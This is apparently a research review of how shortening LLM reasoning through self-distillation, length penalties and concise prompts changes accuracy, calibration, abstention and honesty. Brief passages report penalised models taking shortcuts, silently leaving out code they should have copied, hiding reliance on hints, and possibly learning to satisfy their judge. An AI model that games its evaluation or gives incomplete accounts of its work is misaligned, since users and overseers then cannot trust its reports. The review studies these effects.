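Every training response had the right answer, so wrong answers can't have caused the damage. Fine-tuning on 800 examples can't explain it either, because the unaided traces, which served as a control, did little damage. But the guided traces were a sixth as long as the unaided ones and expressed less doubt, and they may also contain steps that only make sense to a model that has been given the solution. The comparison shows that training on short, certain traces of this kind is harmful, but not which of their features causes the harm.

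The student-and-teacher version had similar effects. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the DeepSeek model's AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40%. Plain GRPO on the same problems instead raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 and slightly increased the number of markers. With the student-and-teacher version, accuracy fell by 12% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, and by 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

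An AIME24 problem illustrates how a trained model can go wrong. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. After GRPO, the model correctly answered 45. After self-distillation, it correctly worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's digits must add up to 8, but then left out the second condition and counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. It checked only the example given in the problem, which was bound to pass. Trying 000 over 999 would have exposed the mistake, because the columns then add up to 27 instead of 99.

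### Testing the words of doubt directly

Kim and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out whether losing the words of doubt causes the loss of accuracy. They trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, without a teacher, and changed the advantage $A_t$ wherever the model had written one of the ten markers:

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

In a correct answer with an advantage of +1, every ordinary token gets +1, but each "wait" gets −0.5. Training therefore discourages the markers even in answers it otherwise reinforces. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate. The damage was milder than under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ten penalized words don't cover all the ways a model can express doubt.

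They call this causal evidence, and it does show that accuracy can fall without a teacher that has the solution. It is weaker evidence that the doubt itself matters. Penalising ten common words disrupts the model's writing whatever the words mean, and "check" often introduces a verification step rather than doubt. A run that penalised ten neutral words of similar frequency would separate these effects, much as a penalty on commas would in the length experiment.

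Another of their results suggests that the words expressing uncertainty matter less than the reasoning around them. When they asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its uncertainty markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response. Training on this teacher worked slightly better, but accuracy still fell substantially. A model that already has the solution can write "maybe" on request without exploring any alternative, and a student gains little from copying that.

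The companion paper avoids the visible solution altogether. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, told five models to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps." They collected 800 correct responses from each model and fine-tuned it on them. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the scores convert to whole problems:

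| Model | Before | After | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |

All five models got worse, which is some evidence of an effect, but the first three results rest on very few problems. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored between 3.3 and 13.3 depending on the sampling settings, so its fall to 6.7 is within that range. The settings matter for the largest drop too. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0 at its best setting and 50.0 at temperature 0. In another experiment in the same paper, Kim and colleagues reported base models at their better temperature and fine-tuned models only at temperature 0. If they did that here, the like-for-like fall for this model would be from 50.0 to 43.3,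 or two problems instead of eleven. The direction of the effect is believable because it agrees with the better-controlled fine-tuning in the self-distillation paper, but the sizes in this table are not reliable.

### Redundant and useful doubt

An expression of doubt is useful if it leads the model to find a real mistake, and redundant if the reasoning up to that point was sound. In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 320 responses in which one of four reasoning models questioned itself without any visible error. On average, GPT-5 judged that the reasoning had actually gone wrong in only 24.4% of cases, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

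Kim and colleagues argue that such doubts are worth having anyway, because many errors never produce a contradiction. A model that misreads a condition in its second step can reason consistently from there to a wrong answer, as in the grid problem, with no contradiction to prompt it to go back. Only an unprompted check can catch this kind of error. A needless check usually wastes some tokens, which is a smaller loss than a wrong answer.

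They supported this with an intervention on two Qwen3 base models, whose reasoning rarely expresses doubt. They took failed attempts, cut them off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. The inserted sentence doesn't indicate whether there is an error or where it is. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Some would have done so with a fresh continuation alone, but hardly any of those cut at 90% did.

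The intervention used only attempts already known to be wrong. The same sentence might make the model abandon some right answers if inserted into correct attempts. Only a quarter of spontaneous doubts coincided with real errors, so abandoning even a small share of right answers could cancel much of the gain.

Blocking the markers during use, without any training, lowered the scores of two larger DeepSeek models by around 10%. The models partly got around the block by writing "hold on" or "let me verify" instead, which also suggests that the markers are a rough measure of doubt. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count expressions of uncertainty in the self-distillation experiments. It counted about 21 per response before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation. Counting marker words had given around 180 for the DeepSeek model, so either GPT-5.4 missed many expressions or most of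 the markers don't express doubt. By both measures, self-distillation reduced expressions of doubt.

Some evidence also suggests that models express more doubt than they need. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode uses even more markers of doubt than the DeepSeek model. GRPO reduced its markers and response length, while its accuracy on the unfamiliar tests stayed roughly the same. Self-distillation reduced the markers further, but accuracy fell.

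### Why chemistry gained and mathematics lost

Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed the student-and-teacher method of self-distillation that Kim and colleagues used. In their earlier experiments, it gave higher accuracy than GRPO in science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter responses and fewer markers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between those results and their own to task coverage, meaning how wide a range of problems the training includes and how closely the test problems resemble the training problems.

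The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of just six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The researchers trained on 90% of them and tested on the other 10%, so every test question was of a type the model had seen in training. They used the same 131 programming problems for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems came from separate competitions.

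Once a model has learned a procedure that works for a familiar type of question, checking whether the approach is right mostly wastes tokens. But the first approach to an unfamiliar problem is often wrong, and a model that has learned to proceed without doubt tends not to go back and reconsider it.

To test this, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems, using either self-distillation or GRPO. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training scores fell behind GRPO's. On unseen competition problems, GRPO did better the more problems it had trained on. Self-distillation lowered accuracy most when it used the fewest problems, and even training on the full set left the model below where it started.

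In the small-set runs, the same model looked better on what it had practised and worse on everything else. The chemistry-trained models could have followed the same pattern, with only the improvement measured. Testing them on types of chemistry question they had never seen would check this directly. Chemistry and mathematics also differ in other ways, such as how much depends on recalling a fact or formula, so task coverage may not be the whole explanation.

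### Shortening that kept accuracy

LASER-D, a method from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, shortens reasoning with a bonus instead of a penalty. A correct answer earns an extra 0.5 if it is no longer than a target $L_A$:

$$R(x,y)=C(y)+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\ell(y)\le L_A]$$

$C(y)$ is the usual correctness score. As in Arora and Zanette's reward, length matters only for correct answers, but here a correct answer already under the target length gains nothing from being shorter.

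The target length depends on a question's difficulty, measured by how many of the model's attempts at it succeed. About every 20 steps, the method tests possible targets on a sample of about 500 training questions and picks the shortest that should still allow at least one complete, correct response per question. With eight attempts per question, the target must be long enough for a sixth of the responses to easy questions, a third of those to medium ones and all of those to hard ones. The method therefore puts very little pressure on the model to shorten its responses to hard questions.

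In the ICLR conference version of their paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that LASER-D raised AIME24 accuracy by 5.3 points and used 64% fewer tokens. In the preprint, what appears to be the same result is for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose accuracy rose from 28.9% to 34.2% while its token use fell from 15,956 to 5,750. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 points on the same test. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a variant of the method cut tokens by 38% across four tests and lost about one point of accuracy.

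Self-reflective words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became rarer per token as responses shortened, then partly recovered later in training while responses stayed short. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasoning steps on AIME24. Backtracking fell from over 30% of steps to just above 10%, while verification kept its share. Training may have removed redundant doubt, so that the model abandoned fewer lines of work but still checked its results. However, the responses were much shorter, so the number of verification steps per answer may well have fallen even though their share did not.

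Liu and colleagues' result shows that a model can lose most of its words of doubt in training and still end up more accurate than it started. The gain in accuracy can't be credited to brevity, because they compared the trained model with the model before any of this training, and reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems would probably have raised accuracy even without a length bonus.

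Cruder methods performed worse on the same small model. Cutting off all training responses at 4,096 tokens lowered AIME24 accuracy to 19.2%. Arora and Zanette's reward lowered MATH500 accuracy from 83.9% to 78.1% at one setting. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to models writing overly short responses to simple questions when the reward compares response lengths within a group.

### When a length penalty goes too far

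Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, looked for the point at which shortening answers stops removing redundancy. They computed the correlation between length and correctness among answers to the same question. For example, if four answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and only the two shorter ones are right, the correlation is −0.89. They define a negative average correlation across questions as overthinking, because shorter answers are more often correct, and a positive average as underthinking.

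Under a sustained length penalty, the correlation started negative and moved steadily towards zero. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but also reduced accuracy faster, and gave a worse result for the same amount of shortening. Wang and colleagues conclude that a penalty first removes redundancy and then pushes the model towards underthinking. By their definition, the penalised models moved towards underthinking but did not reach it, because the correlation approached zero without clearly becoming positive.

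The correlation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can safely leave out. Models often write at length when they are stuck, so wrong answers can be long because the problem was too hard, and shortening them won't make them right. The correlation could also weaken just because a penalty makes the answers more alike in length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is a coarse average over many questions, some of which may need more reasoning and others less.

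Their accuracy results are more useful. They trained three models with GRPO, first without a length penalty, then with each of two penalties. They also tried their own method, which gives extra credit to the shortest correct answer in each group and never rewards a wrong answer for being short. The table shows average tokens and percentage accuracy across seven mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
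|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,809 / 68.4 | 9,250 / 68.9 | 7,624 / 55.6 |
| No length penalty | 5,689 / 69.5 | 5,998 / 70.6 | 7,384 / 60.6 |
| Penalty above a fixed length | 4,712 / 66.3 | 4,311 / 67.6 | 5,585 / 61.6 |
| Penalty relative to the group | 2,993 / 60.3 | 3,967 / 64.4 | 5,792 / 60.6 |
| Extra credit for the shortest correct answer | 4,716 / 71.3 | 5,133 / 71.7 | 6,448 / 61.7 |

For Qwen3-4B, the fixed-length penalty and the extra-credit method produced answers of nearly the same length, but their accuracy differed by five points. Length can't explain that gap, so it must matter which answers the training reinforced. For the DeepSeek model, neither penalty did any harm compared with GRPO alone. Wang and colleagues report no error bars, which makes the small differences hard to interpret, but the nine-point loss for Qwen3-4B under the group penalty is too large to dismiss.

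### Accuracy and words of doubt are not calibration

None of these experiments measured calibration. They recorded accuracy, length and words of doubt, without asking the trained models how sure they were of their answers. Kim and colleagues warn that suppressing doubt may lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence, but they did not test this.

Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring confidence with token entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as more tokens become plausible. For the DeepSeek model, average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation and rose to 0.401 after GRPO. The missing markers make up about 1.4% of unaided text and have an average entropy of 1.34, so deleting them alone would lower the average by only about 0.01. The self-distilled model had become more certain of its wording in general. For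 Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, self-distillation barely changed entropy, from 0.100 to 0.099, although Kim and colleagues say that it fell for both models.

Entropy over a whole chain of thought is also a poor indicator of whether the final answer is right. In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues found that entropy declined at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. A model can assign high probability to each next word and still reach a wrong answer.

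Still, the accuracy figures limit how calibration could have changed. After fine-tuning on solution-guided traces, the DeepSeek model scored about 35 points lower on AIME24. Its average confidence would have had to fall by the same amount to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy unchanged. That seems unlikely for a model trained on 800 confident, correct solutions, and Lamparth and colleagues' model didn't lower its stated confidence after a smaller loss of accuracy. With LASER-D, accuracy rose by 5.3 points. If average confidence stayed the same, an overconfident model would have become less overconfident, even though it lost most of its words of doubt. Counting those words is therefore not a way to measure calibration.

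These findings make it more plausible that shortening a chain of thought can cause overconfidence by lowering accuracy, especially on unfamiliar problems. They don't explain the main experiment's drop on TriviaQA, where there was no reasoning to shorten. Measuring calibration in the self-distilled models would take little work, because Kim and colleagues have released the main trained checkpoints. Someone could ask each model for a percentage confidence with every AIME answer, sample repeated attempts at each problem to see how often the answers agree, and compare both measures with accuracy.

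## Tests of calibration, honesty and abstention when reasoning is shortened

Kim and colleagues trained models to stop expressing doubt in their reasoning but didn't ask them how confident they were. Other researchers have shortened reasoning and measured outcomes besides accuracy, such as stated confidence, abstention, or whether a model states what its answer is based on. Their results are mixed. One model became much worse calibrated when researchers removed detours from its chain of thought. Training for shorter reasoning reduced abstention by about a third in some small models but slightly increased it in several larger ones.

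### Changing the reasoning without retraining

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, tend to state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat versions of the same four underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models had better calibration scores in 33 of 36 comparisons.

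Two of the six question sets test factual knowledge, where reasoning hardly changes accuracy, so better calibration there can't come from getting more questions right. On TriviaQA, the test from the main experiment, the chat version of Qwen2.5 was right 72% of the time with an ECE of 0.129, while DeepSeek's reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 was right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. These two models had different training, so the reasoning may not be the only cause. Qwen3 should offer a better comparison because its reasoning can be switched on and off. Its reported ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without. But in the paper's two main tables, all sixteen figures for Qwen3 with reasoning match those for another model, QwQ, so one of the rows is probably a copying mistake.

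To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues took the DeepSeek model's chains of thought and removed one ingredient at a time, using GPT-4.1 for most of the editing. They gave the edited text back to the model as its own reasoning and collected its answer and confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
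| Without the step that assesses confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Cutting the detours from the model's reasoning nearly quadrupled its expected calibration error (ECE) while accuracy stayed the same. The model's stated confidence must therefore have changed, and it almost certainly rose. When the reasoning contained only a direct argument for one answer, with no alternatives, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all. On the other factual question set, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341.

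Removing only the words of doubt did less damage than cutting the detours, and the damage was easier to repair. The model stated either 95% or 65% almost every time. Its 95% answers were generally right and its 65% answers generally wrong, so AUROC rose even though the model had become overconfident. Relabelling the two confidence levels could fix most of the overconfidence. Cutting the detours lowered AUROC as well, which relabelling can't restore.

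This is the most direct evidence that shorter reasoning can cause overconfidence without reducing accuracy. But it comes from one model and involves no training. The model read an edited chain of reasoning that made it look as if no alternative had come up. A model trained to reason briefly would write its own chain, and it might also learn to be less confident after a short one.

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models' reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while the chat models showed no such trend. Adding "Wait" at the end to make the reasoning models continue did not reliably improve their calibration further.

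Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, each labelled in the report as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guess the hidden labels. Its guesses were on average 6% too confident with no reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

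Those figures measure how accurately the model estimates climate scientists' confidence, not how confident it is in its own answers. A model that guesses "high" where the report has "medium" has overestimated the scientists' confidence. The experiment didn't measure the model's confidence in that guess, which might be low. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' findings.

When researchers ask for confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right. A model that has almost stopped reasoning may be giving something closer to the first estimate, which makes its percentages hard to compare with those of a model that reasons at length.

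### Abstention after compression

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 21 comparisons between models and versions of them with shortened reasoning, using the same tests for both. HarmBench measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and MMLU-ProX is a multiple-choice exam in 29 languages. The third test, part of FaithEval, gives the model a passage and a question whose answer isn't in the passage, and counts how often the model points this out. This is a test of abstention, though Zeng and colleagues call it hallucination resistance.

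They conclude that shortening reasoning frequently does harm, which fits the safety results best. HarmBench scores fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons, including a drop of 10 points or more for Qwen3-8B after training with L1, a reinforcement learning method for controlling reasoning length. MMLU-ProX scores fell in 9 comparisons and FaithEval scores in 10, so abstention was about as likely to rise as to fall.

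The table gives the FaithEval results, with the average length of the responses on that test:

| Model | Method | Score before → after (%) | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1, exact length | 51.0 → 34.6 | 1,125 → 395 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1, maximum length | 51.0 → 36.6 | 1,125 → 409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2 → 36.4 | 487 → 691 |
| DeepSeek 7B | L1, exact length | 60.2 → 56.4 | 373 → 362 |
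| DeepSeek 7B | L1, maximum length | 60.2 → 58.4 | 373 → 343 |
| DeepSeek 7B | VeriThinker | 60.2 → 62.8 | 373 → 484 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Preference training | 60.2 → 63.4 | 373 → 231 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, exact length | 75.8 → 79.0 | 523 → 373 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, maximum length | 75.8 → 76.2 | 523 → 326 |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | 75.8 → 75.0 | 523 → 428 |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 75.8 → 75.0 | 523 → 452 |
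| DeepSeek 8B | Five kinds of model merging | 68.4 → 67.2 to 75.0 | 398 → 95 to 326 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Preference training | 68.4 → 75.2 | 398 → 546 |
| QwQ-32B | O1-Pruner | 67.4 → 73.0 | 497 → 383 |

(The other three comparisons used an instruction to be concise, which changed the score by at most 2.4 points.)

All the large losses were in models of 1.5 billion parameters. Among the larger models, the biggest loss was 3.8 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests the test had 500 questions. With so few questions, a difference of three points could easily be chance.

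Response length doesn't explain the pattern well. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to reason at length, lowered its model's abstention by 17 points even though responses became longer. One merged model cut its responses from 398 tokens to 95 and scored 3 points higher. L1 shortened DeepScaleR's responses by 65% and Qwen3-8B's by 29%, so the larger cut could explain part of the difference between those two models, but size and earlier training could too.

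None of the FaithEval questions has an answer in its passage, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. The rise from 75.8% to 79.0% may mean that the model got better at noticing missing information, or just that it declines more often. Testing the same models on answerable questions and counting needless refusals would distinguish the two.

The rows marked "preference training" show Zeng and colleagues' own variant, which used direct preference optimization on pairs in which the preferred response was both shorter and better than the rejected one. On two mathematics tests, this training shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% and left accuracy about the same. The model's HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 for the exact-length version of L1, and its FaithEval score fell by 0.8 points. On the harder AIME24 and AIME25 problems, its reasoning became 4.5% and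 6.7% longer, and it solved one fewer problem in each set of 30.

The variant may have lost less safety than L1 mostly because it shortened responses less, though Zeng and colleagues offer it as proof that shortening can do less damage. On HarmBench itself, the variant cut responses by 5% and L1 cut them by 19%, so the variant lost more safety for each token it removed. A fair comparison would require training both to produce responses of the same length.

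### Charging only correct answers for length

Arora and Zanette's reward, which charges only correct answers for length, takes this form in training:

$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr),\qquad z=\frac{\text{length}-\mu}{s}$$

where accuracy is 1 or 0, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers to the same question, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At α = 0.4, the strongest setting that Arora and Zanette tried, the rewards are:

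| Answer | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Correct, average length | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, any length | – | 0 |

Even an extremely long correct answer earns a reward of about 0.6. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can make a weak penalty act as strongly as a strong one. Arora and Zanette normally leave out this division. When they trained with it, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

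In early 2026, two researchers used this reward without the division to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, an open model from Nvidia, on mathematics problems. They also trained both models with α set to 0 for comparison. The length penalty shortened the models' output considerably, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME25 held up.

Their main test measured honesty. The model answered an MMLU question first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. Whenever the model switched to the hinted option, another language model checked whether its reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Acknowledgements became more common as the researchers strengthened the penalty or trained for longer. The penalised model also more often acknowledged using the hint when asked directly afterwards, at least where its reasoning had mentioned the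 hint.

Shorter responses explain only part of the increase. For the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of it remained after the researchers adjusted for length, and they found no convincing explanation for the remainder. An earlier, similar test found that a length penalty made admissions rarer, but it searched the reasoning only for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model can mention the professor and then claim to have ignored the advice, so the two tests measure different things.

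The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked for the number of spelling errors. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training at α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. With 100 attempts per version, this drop is probably real but not certain. In half of the trained model's failures, it judged the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

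In a programming task, the most compressed model often left out code that it should have copied unchanged, and nothing in its reasoning would have warned a user that it had decided to do so. This was a small failure of honesty, even though the model had become more open about hints.

The researchers found no change in hallucination. A language model judged the final answers that penalised and unpenalised versions of Qwen3-4B gave to 100 real user requests, and rated them about equally for confident false claims and for wavering between positions. A sample of 100 could miss a modest change, but the ratings showed no sign of the large loss of accuracy that Lamparth and colleagues saw. The researchers never asked the models for confidence ratings, so the results don't show whether the penalised models' confidence reflected the higher risk of error from their shortcuts.

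### Rewarding a model for stopping when information is missing

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that when a question lacked essential information, reasoning models typically mentioned the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning. They could have stopped there, but they carried on and often guessed. Chat versions of the same models abstained more reliably. Reasoning models therefore seem worse at declining to answer, even though Yoon and colleagues found that they state their confidence more accurately. The two studies used different models and questions, but their results fit the general point that stated confidence and abstention can change independently.

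Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mix of 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones were school mathematics problems with one number removed. Each model went through GRPO with three different rewards. In all three, accuracy is 1 for correctly answering an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

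1. The first reward is accuracy alone.
2. The second adds a plain length penalty of 0.0001 for each token beyond 200 (or 512 for the largest model), whether the answer is right or wrong.
3. The third, called SURE (sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), penalises only the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information.

With $n$ sentences in the reasoning and the first mention in sentence $k$, the SURE reward is

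$$r=0.5+0.5\,\text{accuracy}-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Suppose a model's reasoning first mentions a missing number in sentence 10. If the model stops at sentence 12 and abstains, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 2/12, or about 0.92. If it writes 40 sentences, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625 for abstaining and 0.125 for guessing. When the reasoning never mentions a gap, the length term is zero, so a wrong guess earns 0.5. The reward is therefore lower for mentioning a gap and guessing anyway than for never mentioning it.

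All three rewards made the models abstain more often when they should. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, reportedly rose by 0.175 on average. That figure appears to cover all three rewards, while the paper's abstract gives 14.7% for SURE. In the table comparing the rewards, the token counts are averages over all four models. The other columns cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, and exclude subjective questions and those with false premises.

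| Training | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy alone | 1,170 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy with a plain length penalty | 243 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SURE | 591 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The accuracy reward alone raised recall by 0.16 while barely shortening the reasoning, so most of the improvement must come from rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions. Adding the plain length penalty cut the reasoning by about four-fifths and left recall unchanged. SURE raised recall by less than either of the other rewards. These figures show that a model can reason much less without becoming less likely to abstain, provided that training also rewards abstention. They don't support the claim in the paper's title that efficient reasoning caused the improvement.

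The plain penalty reduced accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 0.09 across all the models and tests, compared with 0.02 for training for accuracy alone and 0.03 for SURE. It also shortened reasoning far more than SURE did, so SURE's advantage may come partly from leaving the models more room to reason.

For Qwen3-4B, adding the plain penalty seems to have made the model more likely to decline whether or not a question was answerable. On school mathematics, its abstention recall was higher than after training on accuracy alone (0.87 compared with 0.73), but its accuracy on answerable questions was lower (0.63 compared with 0.77). A length penalty could encourage declining because it takes few words. The other three models showed no such gain in recall. Counting refusals on answerable questions would show whether Qwen3-4B declined more of them or answered more of them incorrectly.

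The set-up also made abstention easier than usual, because every prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. The same language model judged abstention in training and in the final test, and the judge's instructions included a label showing whether abstention was expected. The trained models may have learned partly to satisfy that judge. This affects all three rewards, so it matters less when comparing them.

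### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they shortened and in how they scored answers:

| Experiment | What became shorter | Does the length penalty apply to wrong answers? | What scored the answers in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Final answer | Yes | Reward model | Lower trivia accuracy, slightly higher stated confidence |
| Qwen3-4B and Nemotron with Arora and Zanette's reward | Mostly reasoning | No | Check for correctness | More admissions about hints, more shortcuts |
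| Tsvilodub and colleagues, plain penalty | Mostly reasoning | Yes | Language model checking correctness and abstention | Abstention unaffected by the penalty, lower accuracy |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, SURE | Reasoning after a gap is noted | Yes, if the reasoning notes a gap | The same | More abstention, similar accuracy |
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning, by editing | No training | No training | Higher ECE, same accuracy |

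Zeng and colleagues' comparisons don't fit into one row because they cover so many methods.

The possible explanations depend on whether the reasoning or the final answer was shortened. The loss of detours that Yoon and colleagues studied can't explain the main experiment, which had no reasoning to shorten. Conversely, a lack of room for caveats may not explain the effects of shortening a model's reasoning, because its final answer can still have room for them.

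Penalising wrong answers for length may explain some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy held up when the length penalty applied only to correct answers, but fell under Tsvilodub and colleagues' penalty, which applies to wrong answers too. When every answer in a group is wrong, their penalty favours the shortest, although it is too small to make a short wrong answer score above a long correct one (a response at the 4,096-token limit loses only about 0.39). SURE can also penalise wrong answers and kept accuracy, but it shortened reasoning much less. These experiments used different models, questions and amounts of shortening, so the evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would train the same model separately with each kind of penalty until its reasoning reached the same length.

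The choice between a reward model and a correctness check probably matters too. A reward model can favour confident answers, while a check on ordinary mathematics problems ignores confidence but gives no credit for abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a check that credited abstention on more than half of the training questions, and abstention rose under every reward. The mix of training questions therefore seems to affect abstention more than the length penalty does.

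The largest gap is that the researchers who trained models to reason briefly tested abstention, admissions and accuracy, but didn't compare stated confidence with accuracy. Yoon and colleagues made that comparison only on reasoning chains that someone else had edited. Their result gives good reason to expect overconfidence when training removes detours, but a model might avoid it if training removed only the detours it didn't need, as LASER-D may have done.

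## Brevity instructions and fixed output formats

Developers can also get short answers by asking for them. They can prompt a model to be concise, or to reply in JSON (a data format that other programs can read), without changing the model's weights. Comparing one model with and without such a request isolates the effect of the constraint from the effect of training. The comparison can't show that training erodes calibration, only what a training experiment has to rule out. If an ordinary model becomes overconfident when asked for a short answer, then a model trained to be brief may be overconfident just because its answers are short. Lamparth and colleagues used a trivia prompt that requested a brief reply from every version of their model, so the differences between those versions must come from training.

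### Concise prompts and false premises

The best-known evidence on brevity prompts comes from Giskard, a company that sells language model testing and so has an interest in finding faults. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reported that instructions to be concise made most of the models in Giskard's Phare benchmark less resistant to hallucination, by up to 20%. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) give the details in *Phare*. The European Union, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Google DeepMind helped fund the work, and Giskard has published the code and some of the questions so others can check it.

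The relevant part of Phare has 876 questions drawn from satirical websites such as The Onion, in English, French and Spanish. Each is about a made-up story but worded as if the story were real. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections, and a failing answer described a secret agreement between France and Italy. Three language models judge each reply by majority vote, and it passes if it doesn't present the satire as fact. About half of the questions came with one of four concise prompts, and the rest with one of four neutral ones. With the concise prompts, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, including GPT-4o and all three Claude models. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

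Dora suggests that models make things up when told to be brief because a good rebuttal takes more words than a false answer. The scoring rules make this less convincing, since the judges also accept a reply that the event never happened or that the model doesn't know of it. "No such plan exists" is shorter than most false answers. Perhaps models treat a request for brevity as a request for a bare answer, with no comment on the question.

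The prompts also differ in ways other than brevity. Three of the four concise prompts include the instruction that the model "must answer" the question, compared with one of the four neutral ones. That wording could discourage a model from rejecting the question, regardless of how long its answer can be. A cleaner test would compare prompts that differ only in the word "briefly".

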